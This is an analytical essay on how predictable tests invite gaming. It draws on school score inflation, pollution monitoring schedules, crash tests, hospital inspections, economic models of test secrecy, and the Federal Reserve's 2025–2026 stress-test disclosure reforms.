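In *The Source of Lake Wobegon*, Phelps (2010) reanalysed Cannell's data to measure how far each state's scores exceeded the national norm, after allowing for its NAEP performance. States with lax security exceeded the norm by 10.6 percentile points, and those with tight security by 8.9. That fits his view, but the difference by stakes was larger. States with a high-stakes test exceeded the norm by 11.4 points, and those without one by 8.2. He notes that this difference was not statistically significant, and each comparison rests on at most 25 states. Nearly all of Cannell's data also came from separate, low-stakes tests, so the figures are weak evidence about inflation on high-stakes ones.

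Phelps also objects that the 1991 district's test was not really high-stakes, since the researchers counted public reporting of scores as a stake. This is a fair point about terminology, but if he is right, publicity alone was enough to inflate scores, and the problem extends beyond high-stakes tests. Pupils in that district did equally well on a parallel form they had not seen, which is evidence against leaked questions as the main cause. Tighter security can stop a teacher from copying the questions or altering the answers, but not from spending less time on untested topics.

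He also argues that tricks for answering multiple-choice questions probably account for only a small part of gains as large as Kentucky's. Studies of commercial courses for the SAT, a university entrance exam, found average gains of only 0.09 standard deviations in the verbal part and 0.16 in mathematics. But a few weeks of coaching is a poor guide to what a school can achieve by reorganising a whole year's teaching around a test.

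Phelps objects to audit tests because pupils do not try hard when nothing depends on the result, which can make their scores too low. But if pupils make equally little effort in every round, the change between rounds is unaffected, as Klein and colleagues argue. Effort could explain a difference in trends only if pupils tried less hard on NAEP over time or harder on the state test. Jacob's results suggest that the second happened in Chicago. A gain from extra effort on one test is still specific to that test, though it is less troubling than a gain from false answers or neglected subjects. Phelps himself relied on NAEP to adjust his figures in 2010, though in 2017 he called it a fallacy to treat low-stakes tests as always reliable enough for an audit.

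Differences in content between the tests are harder to rule out as an explanation. A critic in Nonpartisan Education Review complains that studies of this kind do not control for them, but Jacob compared individual questions from the Texas test and NAEP. NAEP's open-ended questions and use of calculators did not explain why scores on the state test had risen faster. A fuller comparison of skills and formats explained it for fourth-graders but not for eighth-graders.

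A critic can read the fourth-grade result as showing that Texas pupils improved at what Texas had chosen to teach, while Koretz reads it as showing that they improved at what the state test happened to emphasise. Which description is right depends on what people take the score to mean. A parent who reads that mathematics scores are up probably assumes that pupils improved across the whole subject.

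### Gains that appeared on other tests

The same audit tests provide the best evidence that accountability did some good. *Test Based Accountability* (Loveless, 2005) describes a study in which Martin Carnoy and Susanna Loeb rated the strength of each state's accountability system. Between 1996 and 2000, the share of eighth-graders who reached at least the basic level in mathematics on NAEP rose more in states with stronger systems.

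Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob estimated the effect of the federal law in *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (2011). They compared states where the law changed a lot with states where it changed little because they already held schools accountable for scores. They found that by 2007 the law had raised fourth-grade mathematics scores on NAEP by about 0.2 standard deviations. They also found some improvement in eighth-grade mathematics, especially among weaker pupils, but none in fourth-grade reading.

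National trends fit this only loosely. *Gauging Growth* (Fuller, Wright and colleagues, 2007) found that earlier progress among fourth-graders had largely faded after 2002, though gains in mathematics continued. A law can still help while progress slows, if scores would have risen even less without it.

Koretz accepts that accountability improved younger pupils' mathematics, but argues in his book *The Testing Charade* (2017) that it did more harm than good overall. The economist Dan Goldhaber reviewed the book in Education Next ("A Gloomy Perspective on High-Stakes Testing"). According to Koretz's reply, Goldhaber pointed to the gains in mathematics and to rising NAEP scores in Washington, D.C., and cited the Chicago estimate to suggest that cheating was limited.

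Koretz answered that the mathematics gains seem to fade before pupils leave high school, and that two other respected tests show much smaller gains. He added that some of the improvement may have come at the expense of other subjects. By Koretz's account, Goldhaber acknowledged the fading but not the other two reservations, and did not dispute the evidence on score inflation. Whether accountability was worthwhile depends on how much weight you give to better arithmetic at age ten against lost science lessons and misleading scores, and the two men weigh these differently.

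Adult outcomes are a useful check on test scores because schools aren't rated on them. David Deming and colleagues followed Texas pupils from the 1990s into adulthood in *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (2016). Pupils at schools in danger of receiving the lowest rating scored higher in mathematics, were later more likely to complete a four-year degree, and earned more at age 25. So at least some of what they had learned was useful outside the test.

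Schools with a chance of a higher rating moved more low-scoring pupils into special education, where their scores did not count. Those pupils later completed less education and earned less.

The most discussed recent gains are in Mississippi, where Stanford's Lemann Center (2026) reports very large improvements on NAEP since the 1990s in fourth-grade reading and mathematics and in eighth-grade mathematics. The state has not made the same gains in eighth-grade reading. Most analysts credit the gains to Mississippi's early reading programmes, which combine phonics with teacher training. Because the gains appeared on NAEP, preparation for a state test probably does not explain them, but selection remains a concern. Under a 2013 law, Mississippi holds back many third-graders who fail a reading test, which changes who is in fourth grade when NAEP takes its sample.

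## Is advance knowledge itself the cause?

Advance knowledge of a test leads people to game it only when they also have a reason to want a better result. European car makers knew the NEDC's rules for years before official fuel figures began to drift away from fuel use on the road, which happened when a low figure became worth much more money. Weak enforcement can also produce false results without any advance knowledge. On New York's high-school exit exams, markers raised the scores of about 40% of the pupils who had just missed a pass, according to Andrews's *Test-score inflation can boost graduation rates but comes with consequences* (2016). For most of the period, these markers were teachers at the pupils' own schools. The practice fell by about 80% in 2011 after the state changed its marking rules.

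Separating predictability from these other causes requires a comparison in which the stakes and enforcement stay the same and only the predictable part of the test varies. Studies of school tests, air pollution and crash safety come close to this.

### Questions that came back every year

Each American state has standards for what pupils should learn in each subject. If the test covers the same standards every year, teachers can work out which lessons will raise scores.

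Koretz (2015), in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*, treats a test score as a composite of "performance elements", meaning anything that affects how well a pupil does. In its simplest form this is a weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p is the pupil's performance on an element, and w is the element's test weight, or how much that element affects the score. The knowledge people want to infer from the score combines the same elements but weights each by its importance. Because tests are short, many important elements have a test weight of zero in any given year.

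Suppose a subject has ten equally important skills and the test covers five (the numbers are invented). A teacher shifts lesson time from five of the skills to the other five, so pupils gain 10 points on each skill taught more and lose 10 on each skill taught less. If the test always covers the five skills taught more, the score rises by 10 points although pupils know no more overall. If the examiner picks five skills at random each year, the teacher can expect no gain. The stakes and the teaching are the same in both cases, and only the predictability of the test differs.

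Koretz calls this shift in teaching time "reallocation" and distinguishes it from coaching on a test's incidental features. One preparation book for the Massachusetts tests advised pupils to memorise common whole-number solutions to Pythagoras's theorem, such as side lengths of 3, 4 and 5. Pupils who do this can answer some questions without understanding the theorem, as long as the examiners keep using those triangles.

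Education Week printed two questions, from 2007 and 2008, that show how closely one year's test can resemble the last. Both asked pupils to convert a four-digit number from words into figures, and both numbers had a zero in the tens place. The wrong answers followed the same pattern in the same order, and the right answer was C both times.

In *The roots of score inflation*, Holcombe, Jennings and Koretz (2013) looked for such opportunities in two states' tests. Opportunities may go unused, so pupils' results matter too. In *"Teaching to the Test" in the NCLB Era*, Jennings and Bearak (2014) found that pupils did better on questions about standards that had made up a larger share of the state's test in earlier years. Jennings and Bearak take this as a sign that teachers had aimed their lessons at the skills they expected to be tested.

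All the questions in this comparison come from the same high-stakes tests, so pressure to raise scores cannot by itself explain why pupils did better on one standard than on another. A dishonest marker would also have no obvious reason to favour the standards that had appeared most often in the past.

However, states may ask most often about the most important standards, which good teachers would spend more time on anyway. Questions on some standards may also be easier. And without an audit test, the comparison cannot show how much of a state's overall gain was specific to its test. The urban district that changed its test in the 1980s provides some evidence on this last point, because scores there fell when the questions became unfamiliar, even though teachers remained under strong pressure throughout.

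### Air pollution one day in six

The best evidence on timing comes from American monitors of particulate matter, the tiny airborne particles from traffic, industry and other sources. Most monitors collected particles on a filter, which somebody had to fetch and send to a laboratory. Running a monitor every day cost about $41,000 a year, compared with $21,000 for one day in six. The EPA therefore let many sites run only every sixth day, and it published the next year's sampling dates at the end of each year.

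If a county exceeds the limits, its factories face stricter rules and more frequent inspections, and the federal government can withhold road funding. Local officials and businesses therefore had a reason to keep the air clean on monitored days, and they knew which days those were.

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, compared those days with the others using a NASA satellite that passes over at about 10.30 every morning. Its instrument estimates the amount of particles in the air from how they scatter and absorb sunlight. Zou used its readings from 2001 to 2013 for the areas around 1,193 monitoring sites in 563 counties.

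The six-day schedule makes this a strong design because hardly anything except the monitoring repeats every six days. Traffic and industry follow a seven-day week, so monitored days fall equally often on every day of the week.

Particle levels were 1.6% higher on unmonitored days than on monitored ones, which is similar to the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. Levels did not differ significantly among the five unmonitored days, dropped on the day the monitor ran and then returned to their previous level.

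Zou also looked at places where people had less reason to respond to the schedule, or none.

| Sites | Did the readings count towards a legal limit? | Days without monitoring | Pollution gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored every sixth day | Yes | 5 in 6 | 1.6% |
| Monitored every third day | Yes | 2 in 3 | Under 0.3%, not statistically significant |
| Monitored every day | Yes | None | None found |
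| Monitors for other hazardous pollutants, mostly every sixth day | No | Mostly 5 in 6 | None found |
| Former six-day sites, after the monitor closed | No | All | None found |

The monitors for other hazardous pollutants mostly ran on the same published dates, but no legal limit depended on their readings, and pollution did not dip when they ran. So knowing the dates was not enough. At the sites with daily monitoring, the limits applied but there were no unmonitored days to exploit, and again there was no dip. The dip appeared only where people had an incentive and knew which days would be unmonitored.

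The gap was also larger when a county had more to lose. It exceeded 7% after a month in which fine-particle levels had been above 15 micrograms per cubic metre, the annual limit at the time, but there was no gap when pollution had been far below the limit. Large gaps clustered in parts of California, Montana, southern Texas and the Midwest.

A gap of 1.6% was probably trivial for most counties. But with a gap of 7%, if a monitor recorded an average of 15 micrograms, the true average would be almost 16, assuming that particles near the ground fell in the same proportion as those the satellite measured. The error was greatest where it could hide a violation.

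It is less certain who arranged the cleaner days. Many factories would have had to coordinate to do it, and unlike local governments, they do not usually see last month's monitoring results. Local governments also issue public warnings when they expect bad air, asking residents to drive less and save energy. In records covering 346 areas, Zou found that officials were about 10% more likely to begin a warning on a monitored day. That is only about 100 extra warnings out of 6,232, too few to explain much of the gap by themselves, but they do show that some officials probably had the schedule in mind.

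The satellite cannot show which chimney or office was responsible, and it takes one reading in the morning, while a ground monitor averages a whole day. No county had a secret schedule to compare with the published one, either. But people could hardly have cleaned up on the right days, year after year, without knowing the dates. When 490 of the six-day sites closed, pollution rose on the days they would have run and changed little on the others. Zou concludes that people had been cutting pollution because of the monitoring, not just moving it to another day.

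### Crashing the other side of the car

In 2012, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by car insurers, introduced a demanding crash test called the small overlap test. A car hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph (64 km/h) with only the outer quarter of its width, on the driver's side. This imitates a crash in which the front corner strikes a tree, a pole or another vehicle. The impact largely misses the main structure that protects people in other frontal crashes.

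By June 2016, 13 manufacturers had responded by changing the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three quarters of these then earned the top rating, "good". IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports the results of crashing seven small SUVs with that rating on the passenger's side instead. Only one, the Hyundai Tucson, performed well enough for another "good". Three would have received "acceptable", two "marginal" and one, the Toyota RAV4, "poor".

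In the RAV4, the structure pushed as much as 13 inches (33 cm) further into the passenger's space than it had into the driver's, and the door opened. In the Nissan Rogue, the pillar that holds the door hinges tore off. The research paper on these tests, *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses* (Mueller and Nolan, 2016), gives this greater intrusion as the main reason for the different ratings.

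Some difference between the two sides is normal. The parts that hold the steering wheel and pedals may also brace the driver's footwell, and results vary a little from one crash to the next. IIHS thought that ordinary variation could explain the small differences it found in the Tucson and the Honda CR-V. Such variation could not easily explain the difference in the RAV4. With their bumper covers off, the RAV4 and the Rogue were visibly different on the two sides.

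The engineers also ran an older test, in which the barrier covers 40% of the car's width, on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and the CR-V. Both cars did about as well as on the driver's side and would have earned a "good" rating. Becky Mueller, who led the study, pointed out that manufacturers sell many models around the world, and that countries where people drive on the left run this test on the other side of the car. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test, so manufacturers knew that only the left side would count in that crash.

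The RAV4 therefore protected its passenger well in the type of crash that testers might run on either side, but poorly in the type they ran on only one side. A careless manufacturer or a weak regulator would not explain this difference within the same car. However, IIHS compared the two tests in only two vehicles, and its seven SUVs were not a random sample of the market.

The result doesn't show bad faith either. Many cars carry only a driver, and IIHS had encouraged manufacturers to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more models sooner. One carmaker gave a similar explanation in Cars.com's *IIHS Finds Front Passenger Gets Less Crash Protection, May Add New Test*, saying it had fixed the driver's side first because re-engineering both would have taken longer. These changes made drivers safer. The rating misled only people who thought it covered both front seats, but that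 is an easy mistake to make, and more than 1,600 right-front passengers died in frontal crashes in the United States in 2014.

Advance knowledge then helped the passengers. The industry learned from the 2016 results that a passenger-side rating might follow, and IIHS introduced one in 2017. *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (The Truth About Cars, 2017) quotes Mueller as saying that "some manufacturers were paying attention". Many of the mid-size cars in the first official round had improved passenger airbags that seemed designed for the new test and for another that the government was considering. By April 2018, five of the seven small SUVs in a further round earned a "good" rating (*IIHS Rates Five Small SUVs Good*, FenderBender, 2018). Manufacturers evidently could protect both sides once both were rated, although the rounds covered different sets of models and so are not a strict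 before-and-after comparison.

### Do random or unannounced inspections change much?

An experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat gives some reason to doubt that predictable checks are the whole problem. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) arranged for one group of factories to receive twice as many inspections as usual, with the extra visits assigned at random. These factories complied with the pollution rules only slightly more often than the others.

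The researchers think the extra visits did little because they went to the wrong factories. When inspectors chose where to go, they concentrated on the factories they expected to be dirtiest. Half of all factories received less than one visit a year, while the worst might receive ten. Duflo and colleagues estimate that a visit the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as a random one. That figure comes from simulations with an economic model, so it is less certain than the experimental result. The regulator also had poor information about pollution, and the researchers conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

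The experiment changed how often inspectors came and how they chose which factories to visit. It did not compare announced visits with unannounced ones, so it does not show whether factories tidy up when they know the date. It does show that inspections can be hard to predict and still achieve little if most of them are at factories where there is not much to find.

Hiding the date of an inspection can prevent people from preparing for it, but it doesn't stop them from behaving differently while it is under way. In 2006 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, began to inspect them without warning. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) found that patients admitted during these inspections were less likely to die than patients admitted in the surrounding weeks. The hospitals could not have prepared for a date they didn't know, so staff most likely took more care once they saw the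 inspectors.

A car on rollers has no inspector to detect, so Volkswagen's engineers needed the published speed schedule to make the car recognize the test. Advance knowledge matters less when those taking a test can easily tell that they are being tested.

In a Danish trial, unannounced hospital inspections found no more problems than announced ones, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals' Patient Safety*, a plan for an Australian study. If hospitals had been hiding serious problems before announced visits, the surprise visits should have found more. Perhaps a few weeks' notice is too short to hide the problems accreditation inspectors look for. Australia has nevertheless made short-notice inspections compulsory for all its hospitals, after a trial there in 2017.

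Standards that hospitals know in advance may even do some good. A review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, counted 15 studies that linked accreditation to better results for patients, five that found no such effect and none that found overall harm. Many of the positive results on mortality came from comparing hospitals that met more of the standards with hospitals that met fewer. Well-run hospitals may simply be better at both meeting standards and treating patients.

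### When does knowing the test lead to gaming?

Three conditions explain most of these results, if the tested party has a reason to want a better result. This explanation is an inference from a few cases in different fields, and no single study has tested the three conditions together.

**The test covers only a small part of what it is meant to represent.** A monitor that runs every sixth day measures pollution on about 61 days a year. If a city cuts pollution by 6% on those days alone, the monitor records a 6% drop, but the average over the year falls by only 1%. If the monitor runs every day, the two figures are the same, and knowing the schedule gives no advantage. The older crash test similarly covered both sides of cars sold around the world, because some countries tested one side and some tested the other.

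**The tested party can act on that part separately.** Zou found that counties with many wood-product manufacturers were especially likely to have large pollution gaps. These plants ran at about 60% of capacity, so they could move production from one day to another. Coal-fired power stations emit far more particles, but they often run around the clock, and cutting back for a single day would be very costly. Car makers could strengthen one side of a car's body with a few extra millimetres of material. If the tested party cannot separate the tested part in this way, it can only do better on the test by improving the rest as well.

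**Improving only during the test is cheaper than improving generally.** A public warning on a monitored day costs a city much less than cleaning up its industry. The saving shrinks as the test covers more. Monitoring every third day requires twice as many clean days as monitoring every sixth day, which may be why Zou found such a small gap between monitored and unmonitored days at three-day sites. But at three-day sites far from any daily monitor, pollution still fell significantly on monitored days.

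## When should a tester announce the test, and when keep it secret?

When people game the parts of a test they can predict, the tester can keep its contents secret. Economists who have modelled the problem agree that this sometimes works, but they have also found conditions in which a secret test motivates nobody or makes people too cautious, and a published one works better. The right choice depends largely on how much people stand to lose by failing, and on whether the tester wants to change their behaviour or only measure it.

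### Rewards for the measurable part

Holmström and Milgrom (1991) argue in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* that many employers pay a fixed wage, even when they could measure output and pay for it, because most jobs combine several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. Rewarding the measurable tasks makes people work harder, but it also draws their attention away from the rest. One of their examples was the American dispute over paying teachers by test scores, which critics said would lead teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

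Another example is a builder who renovates a house. The owner can easily check whether he finishes on time, but not how much care he takes, and a job done without care is worthless to her. The builder enjoys a certain amount of work and will do that much for a fixed wage. Since he doesn't mind how he divides his time between speed and care, he follows the owner's wishes. If she adds a bonus for speed, every hour he spends on care reduces his bonus, so he stops taking care. Her best contract is therefore a fixed wage with no bonus.

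The result is this extreme because the builder can switch freely between speed and care. Holmström and Milgrom also consider a teacher who would teach both a tested and an untested skill without any bonus. If the test measures the first skill without error, the best reward for each extra unit of it is

reward = b − ku

Here b is the value of an extra unit of the tested skill, u is the value of a unit of the untested skill, and k is how much of the untested skill the teacher gives up for each extra unit of the tested one. With invented values of 10 for b and 8 for u, the best reward is 6 if k is 0.5 and zero if k is 1.25. If teaching the tested skill makes the other easier to teach, k is negative and the reward should be more than 10. If the teacher dislikes risk, the reward should be weaker when the test is less accurate.

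Secrecy does not help when some of the work cannot be measured, because a surprise test cannot measure it either. Holmström and Milgrom suggest weaker rewards, or dividing the work so that one person does the measurable tasks for strong rewards and another does the rest. Secrecy helps when the tester could measure any part of the subject but lacks the resources to measure all of it.

### Ten police officers on a hundred miles of road

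In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, the economist Edward Lazear (2006) compared school exams to catching speeding drivers, and used the comparison to work out when a school should announce what an exam will cover.

Suppose a road is 100 miles long and ten police officers can each watch one mile. A driver gains 5 from speeding on any mile, the fine is 100, and everyone knows how many officers there are. If the police keep their positions secret, each mile has a one in ten chance of being watched. A driver who speeds can then expect to lose 10 per mile in fines, more than the gain of 5, so nobody speeds. If the police announce their positions, drivers slow down for those ten miles and speed on the other 90.

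If the fine is reduced to 40 and the officers' positions are secret, the expected fine is only 4 per mile. That is less than the 5 a driver gains by speeding, so drivers speed along the whole road. If the positions are announced, a driver who speeds past an officer loses 40 for certain to gain 5, so the ten watched miles stay safe.

| Fine | Expected fine per mile if positions are secret | Miles without speeding, positions secret | Miles without speeding, positions announced |
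|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 40 | 4 | 0 | 10 |

Secrecy works when the fine, multiplied by the share of the road with an officer on it, exceeds the gain from speeding, which on this road requires a fine above 50. Between 5 and 50, the police should announce their positions. Below 5, neither policy deters anyone.

Each quantity has a counterpart in an examination:

| On the road | In an examination |
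|---|---|
| Miles of road | Topics in the subject |
| Police officers | Topics the examiner can afford to test |
| Gain from speeding on a mile | Effort a pupil saves by not learning a topic |
| Fine | What a pupil loses by not knowing a topic that comes up |
| Announcing positions | Publishing the list of topics that will come up |

A pupil who finds studying very hard may give up if any of 100 topics could be on the test, but will learn ten if the examiner names them. Lazear concluded that schools should announce the exact requirements to pupils who find learning hard, while a vaguer standard leads more able pupils to learn more.

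Most classes contain both pupils who find studying easy and pupils who find it hard. Suppose an exam tests ten of 100 topics, and a pupil loses 40 points for each tested topic they don't know. Learning a topic takes effort equivalent to 2 points for some pupils and 8 for others. If the topics are secret, each has a one-in-ten chance of being tested, so skipping one loses 4 points on average. The pupils who find studying easy then learn all 100 topics, and the others learn none. If the examiner names the ten topics, everyone learns those ten. Secrecy therefore produces more learning in total if over a tenth of the class finds studying easy, but the weakest pupils learn nothing.

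As a middle course, the police could keep the fine at 40 and announce that all ten officers will be somewhere on a particular 75-mile stretch. The expected fine there would be 5.33 per mile, enough to deter speeding on the whole stretch. Alternatively, they could hire three more officers, which would raise the expected fine on the whole road to 5.2 per mile. An examiner takes a similar middle course by publishing a syllabus that covers part of the subject and keeping the questions secret. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) reaches a related conclusion about policing, that occasional periods of unusually heavy surveillance can be part of the best strategy for keeping crime down.

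The speeding example assumes that drivers know the odds and that slowing down on one mile does not make them drive faster on another. The second assumption fails for Holmström and Milgrom's teacher, who has less time for other topics after spending more on the tested ones. Announcing the tested topics can then reduce what pupils learn about the others, so the case for announcing them is weaker than the table suggests.

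Lazear was also asking how to make people learn, which is different from finding out what they know. With the fine at 40, a pupil who is told the ten topics in advance learns 10% of the subject and scores 100%. If the topics are kept secret, the same pupil learns nothing and accurately scores zero. Announcing the topics therefore produces more learning but a far more misleading score. That may be worthwhile for a school, but a regulator deciding whether a car may go on sale needs the accurate score.

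### Keeping the weights uncertain

A tester can publish everything a test contains and still keep secret how much each part will count. As early as 1830, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham recommended leaving candidates for the civil service unsure which part of their studies the examiners would test, to make "aptitude of equal necessity in relation to every part". Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, cite Bentham along with more recent examples. Law schools, for instance, knew exactly how the magazine U.S. News weighted the indicators in its rankings. Some admitted fewer full-time students to raise their median entrance scores, or created jobs for their own graduates to improve their employment figures.

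In Ederer and colleagues' model, an employer wants a worker to put effort into two tasks. One task is easier for the worker, but only he knows which. His pay is a weighted sum of his measured results on both. They prove that if the worker knows the weights, no such formula can get both kinds of worker to put effort into both tasks. Letting workers choose from a menu of formulas does not solve the problem either.

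The employer can do better by writing two pay formulas, each favouring a different task, picking one at random, and not telling the worker which until he has finished. In an invented example, the worker has ten hours and produces 1.1 units an hour on the first task and 1 on the second. The table shows his pay.

| How he spends ten hours | Known weights, 2 per unit on each task | Random formula, 3 for first task and 1 for second | Random formula, 1 for first task and 3 for second |
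|---|---|---|---|
| All on the first task | 22 | 33 | 11 |
| Five hours on each | 21 | 21.5 | 20.5 |

When the worker knows the weights, he spends all ten hours on the first task. With the random choice, his average pay is still 22 for concentrating on one task and 21 for dividing his time, but concentrating now pays either 33 or 11. A worker who dislikes risk will divide his time, giving up 1 on average to avoid that gamble. One who is indifferent to risk, or much better at one of the tasks, will still concentrate.

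An employer has to pay workers more to bear uncertainty. Ederer and colleagues show that some open scheme is better than a random one if the worker has no private knowledge of which task is easier, if he does not mind risk enough to divide his effort, or if the employer has too little need for balance between the tasks. The random scheme is better than every open one when, for example, the worker only slightly prefers one task, or when he strongly dislikes risk and the employer measures his results accurately.

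The method may be less useful against large companies because it depends on risk. A manufacturer that sells forty models can risk gambling on the weights in one model's test, though probably not if failure would stop it from selling anything.

### A published test that allows for cheating

Lazear assumes that the tester sees real performance, as do Ederer and colleagues, but Volkswagen's cars faked theirs. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) works out how a regulator should design a test when the manufacturer knows the design and can secretly falsify the result. It assumes that falsification costs more the further the result is from the truth. The cost can include expected fines and damage to the firm's reputation.

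Suppose the legal limit for a pollutant is 80 milligrams per kilometre. Approval is worth €10 million to a manufacturer, and lowering the reading by falsification costs €1 million per milligram (again, invented figures). If the pass mark equals the limit, a car that emits 89 will pass, because its maker can spend €9 million to gain €10 million. The regulator should therefore require a reading of 70 or less, so that all legal cars pass and no others do. The maker of a car that emits 81 would then have to spend €11 million, which is more than approval is worth. A car that emits 75 is legal but misses the pass mark, so its maker would spend €5 million on falsifying the result to get approval.

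Perez-Richet and Skreta prove that, strange as it seems, the best test has to rely on manufacturers of legal cars to cheat. They call this "productive falsification".

Cheaper falsification makes the problem harder. At €100,000 per milligram, even a pass mark of zero would not deter the maker of the 81-milligram car, who could fake a perfect reading for €8.1 million and keep €1.9 million of the €10 million that approval is worth. The regulator may then have to approve some illegal cars at random. If an honest reading of 81 has a 19% chance of approval, the maker gets the same €1.9 million on average by being honest. Dirtier cars get a smaller chance. When falsification is cheaper still, the regulator must also reject some legal cars. When it costs nothing, an ordinary test gives the regulator no useful information.

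In that situation, it helps most to use a test that also detects signs of falsification, so the regulator can discount a good result according to how much falsification it finds. This fits software like Volkswagen's, because copying the code into another car costs almost nothing and the main deterrent to using it is the risk of getting caught.

The theory judges a test only by whether the regulator makes the right decisions, so it ignores the money that makers of legal cars waste on falsification. It also assumes that the regulator knows what falsification costs. No government is likely to approve illegal cars by lottery. The lesson that carries over best is that a regulator who expects some cheating can openly set the pass mark stricter than the real requirement.

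### Should banks see the Federal Reserve's models?

The largest American banks take a yearly test, and people have argued for years about its secrecy. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, invents a severe recession and uses its own models to estimate how much each bank would lose. The result helps determine the bank's "stress capital buffer", extra capital it must hold to absorb losses. regreport.info's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026) describes a scenario for 32 banks in which unemployment reaches 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property loses 39% of its value.

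A bank that knew the test's models could buy assets whose losses the models underestimate. It would do better in the test without being any safer. If many banks bought the same assets, they could all get into trouble at once.

Leitner and Williams (2023), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, accept that a secret model prevents this, but find that it can also make banks avoid socially beneficial investments for fear of failing. To illustrate with made-up figures, suppose a bank would earn 10 on a set of business loans if it passed the test, but lose 60 if the loans made it fail. If it sees a 20% chance of failing, it expects to lose 4 and does not lend, even though the regulator would probably not have objected.

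The regulator can correct this by making the test easier. If the chance of failing drops to 10%, the same loans bring in 3 on average and the bank makes them. But an easier test also lets through some banks that should fail. Leitner and Williams show that revealing part of the model may still be worthwhile, for instance when banks are very willing to take risks or when a shortage of capital would not be very costly. In an earlier version of the paper (2017), they also found that complete secrecy is a mistake if the regulator can set the pass mark but knows too little about the banks.

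For years the Federal Reserve kept its stress-test models mostly secret. Until 2018 it gave only a broad description of them, according to Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020). From 2019 it also disclosed some equations and key variables and showed how the models treated hypothetical loan portfolios, but it never revealed the models completely. Banking groups sued in December 2024 and, according to Hintze (2026), complained that the opaque models produced volatile results.

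On 24 October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to publish its stress test models and to invite comments on them, on any important later changes and on each year's scenarios. It released draft scenarios for 2026 with the proposal (summarised by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, 2025). The board gave several reasons, including "an effort to avoid litigation" (quoted in Finadium's *Fed discloses stress test models and consults on transparency*). Michelle Bowman, the board member in charge of bank supervision, said that public comments would help to correct deficiencies in the models and make the board more accountable. The board also postponed new capital buffers until it had received the comments.

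GRIP's *Fed votes to publish supervisory stress test models* reports that critics feared publication would encourage banks to game the tests. The theory partly supports them, especially since the proposal covered the scenarios as well as the models. If the board had published the models but withheld each scenario until it had fixed the date of the balance sheets under test, banks could have checked its methods without knowing which losses to avoid. That would resemble the announced 75-mile stretch with hidden police.

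The board adopted the changes by six votes to one on 30 September 2026, and the final rules largely follow the proposal. The fullest account is 鲍's article *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. From 2028 the board will also base a bank's buffer on the average of its last two results. It expects the reforms to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level. Banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks each year, and the one that causes the larger loss will count, which should make the test harder to game by preparing for a single shock.

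Michael Barr, who cast the dissenting vote, warned that the changes would significantly weaken the test and with it the banks' ability to withstand a crisis. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the campaign group Better Markets, thinks the board should stop using an increasingly hollow exercise to set capital requirements, and should instead use stress tests flexibly to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. In effect, he wants to separate the measurement from the reward for gaming it. Two banking associations welcomed the reform and said it would make the test more accurate.

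It is too early to tell who is right. The journalist Kyle Campbell (2026) reports in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that the banks' combined capital fell by less in the June 2026 test than in any year since 2020. But the banks had only a few months to study the models, and their capital buffers did not depend on the result. Stronger banks or a milder scenario could also explain the smaller fall. A better check would be to compare later results with the losses banks suffer in a real downturn, or with estimates from a model they haven't seen.

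### Reasons to publish besides better incentives

People who can lose a diploma, a licence or a business because of a test have a strong claim to know what it requires. That is a reason to publish the standard, though not necessarily the questions. A learner driver knows the rules of the road without knowing the examiner's route. Fair notice is harder to give when the tester hides the scoring weights, because people then cannot tell how their work will count. Even so, some legal scholars defend vague standards in tax law because precise rules are easier to exploit.

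Outsiders also need enough detail to repeat a test and check the result. They can often wait until after the test for it, as they do for NAEP's retired questions. But delayed publication protects a test only if the tester keeps paying for new material that differs substantially from the old. In Texas's school tests, the new questions were too similar to the old ones.

Secrecy also gives the tester power. If a hidden model contains an error, the people it harms may never be able to prove it, and a dishonest official can tip off favoured firms. Kyle Campbell (2026), in *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms*, reports that two provisions of the final rules for the American stress tests came from public comments. An independent reviewer with confidential access could catch some of the same errors without the banks seeing the model, though the public would then have to trust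 the reviewer as well as the regulator. But discretion can be valuable when officials know where to look, as Gujarat's pollution inspectors seem to have known.

Finally, publishing a test shows people what to improve. Many car makers improved protection for front passengers once they learned that IIHS, the American insurers' institute, might start to rate it.

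## Which repairs worked, and for how long?

Regulators and researchers have tried to repair gamed tests by changing them, making them harder to predict, having someone else run or mark them, or measuring products after sale. Road tests greatly reduced NOx from new diesels in Europe, and outside marking ended the manipulation of New York's exit exams. A new laboratory test brought official fuel figures closer to fuel use in real driving. But official figures for plug-in hybrids have become less accurate every year since measurements began in 2021, and in November 2026 the European Commission proposed postponing a correction.

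### Surprise tests in the United States

On 25 September 2015, a week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA told car makers that it would add its own tests to the official ones. It could test any car under any conditions that drivers might reasonably meet, and it would not announce the conditions it chose. The published test cycles and limits stayed the same.

Within 16 months, the extra tests showed that Fiat Chrysler's Jeep and Ram diesels emitted more NOx in some normal driving conditions, which led to the January 2017 accusation about undisclosed devices. The company agreed to a $305 million civil penalty in 2019, and its American subsidiary pleaded guilty to a related criminal charge in 2022.

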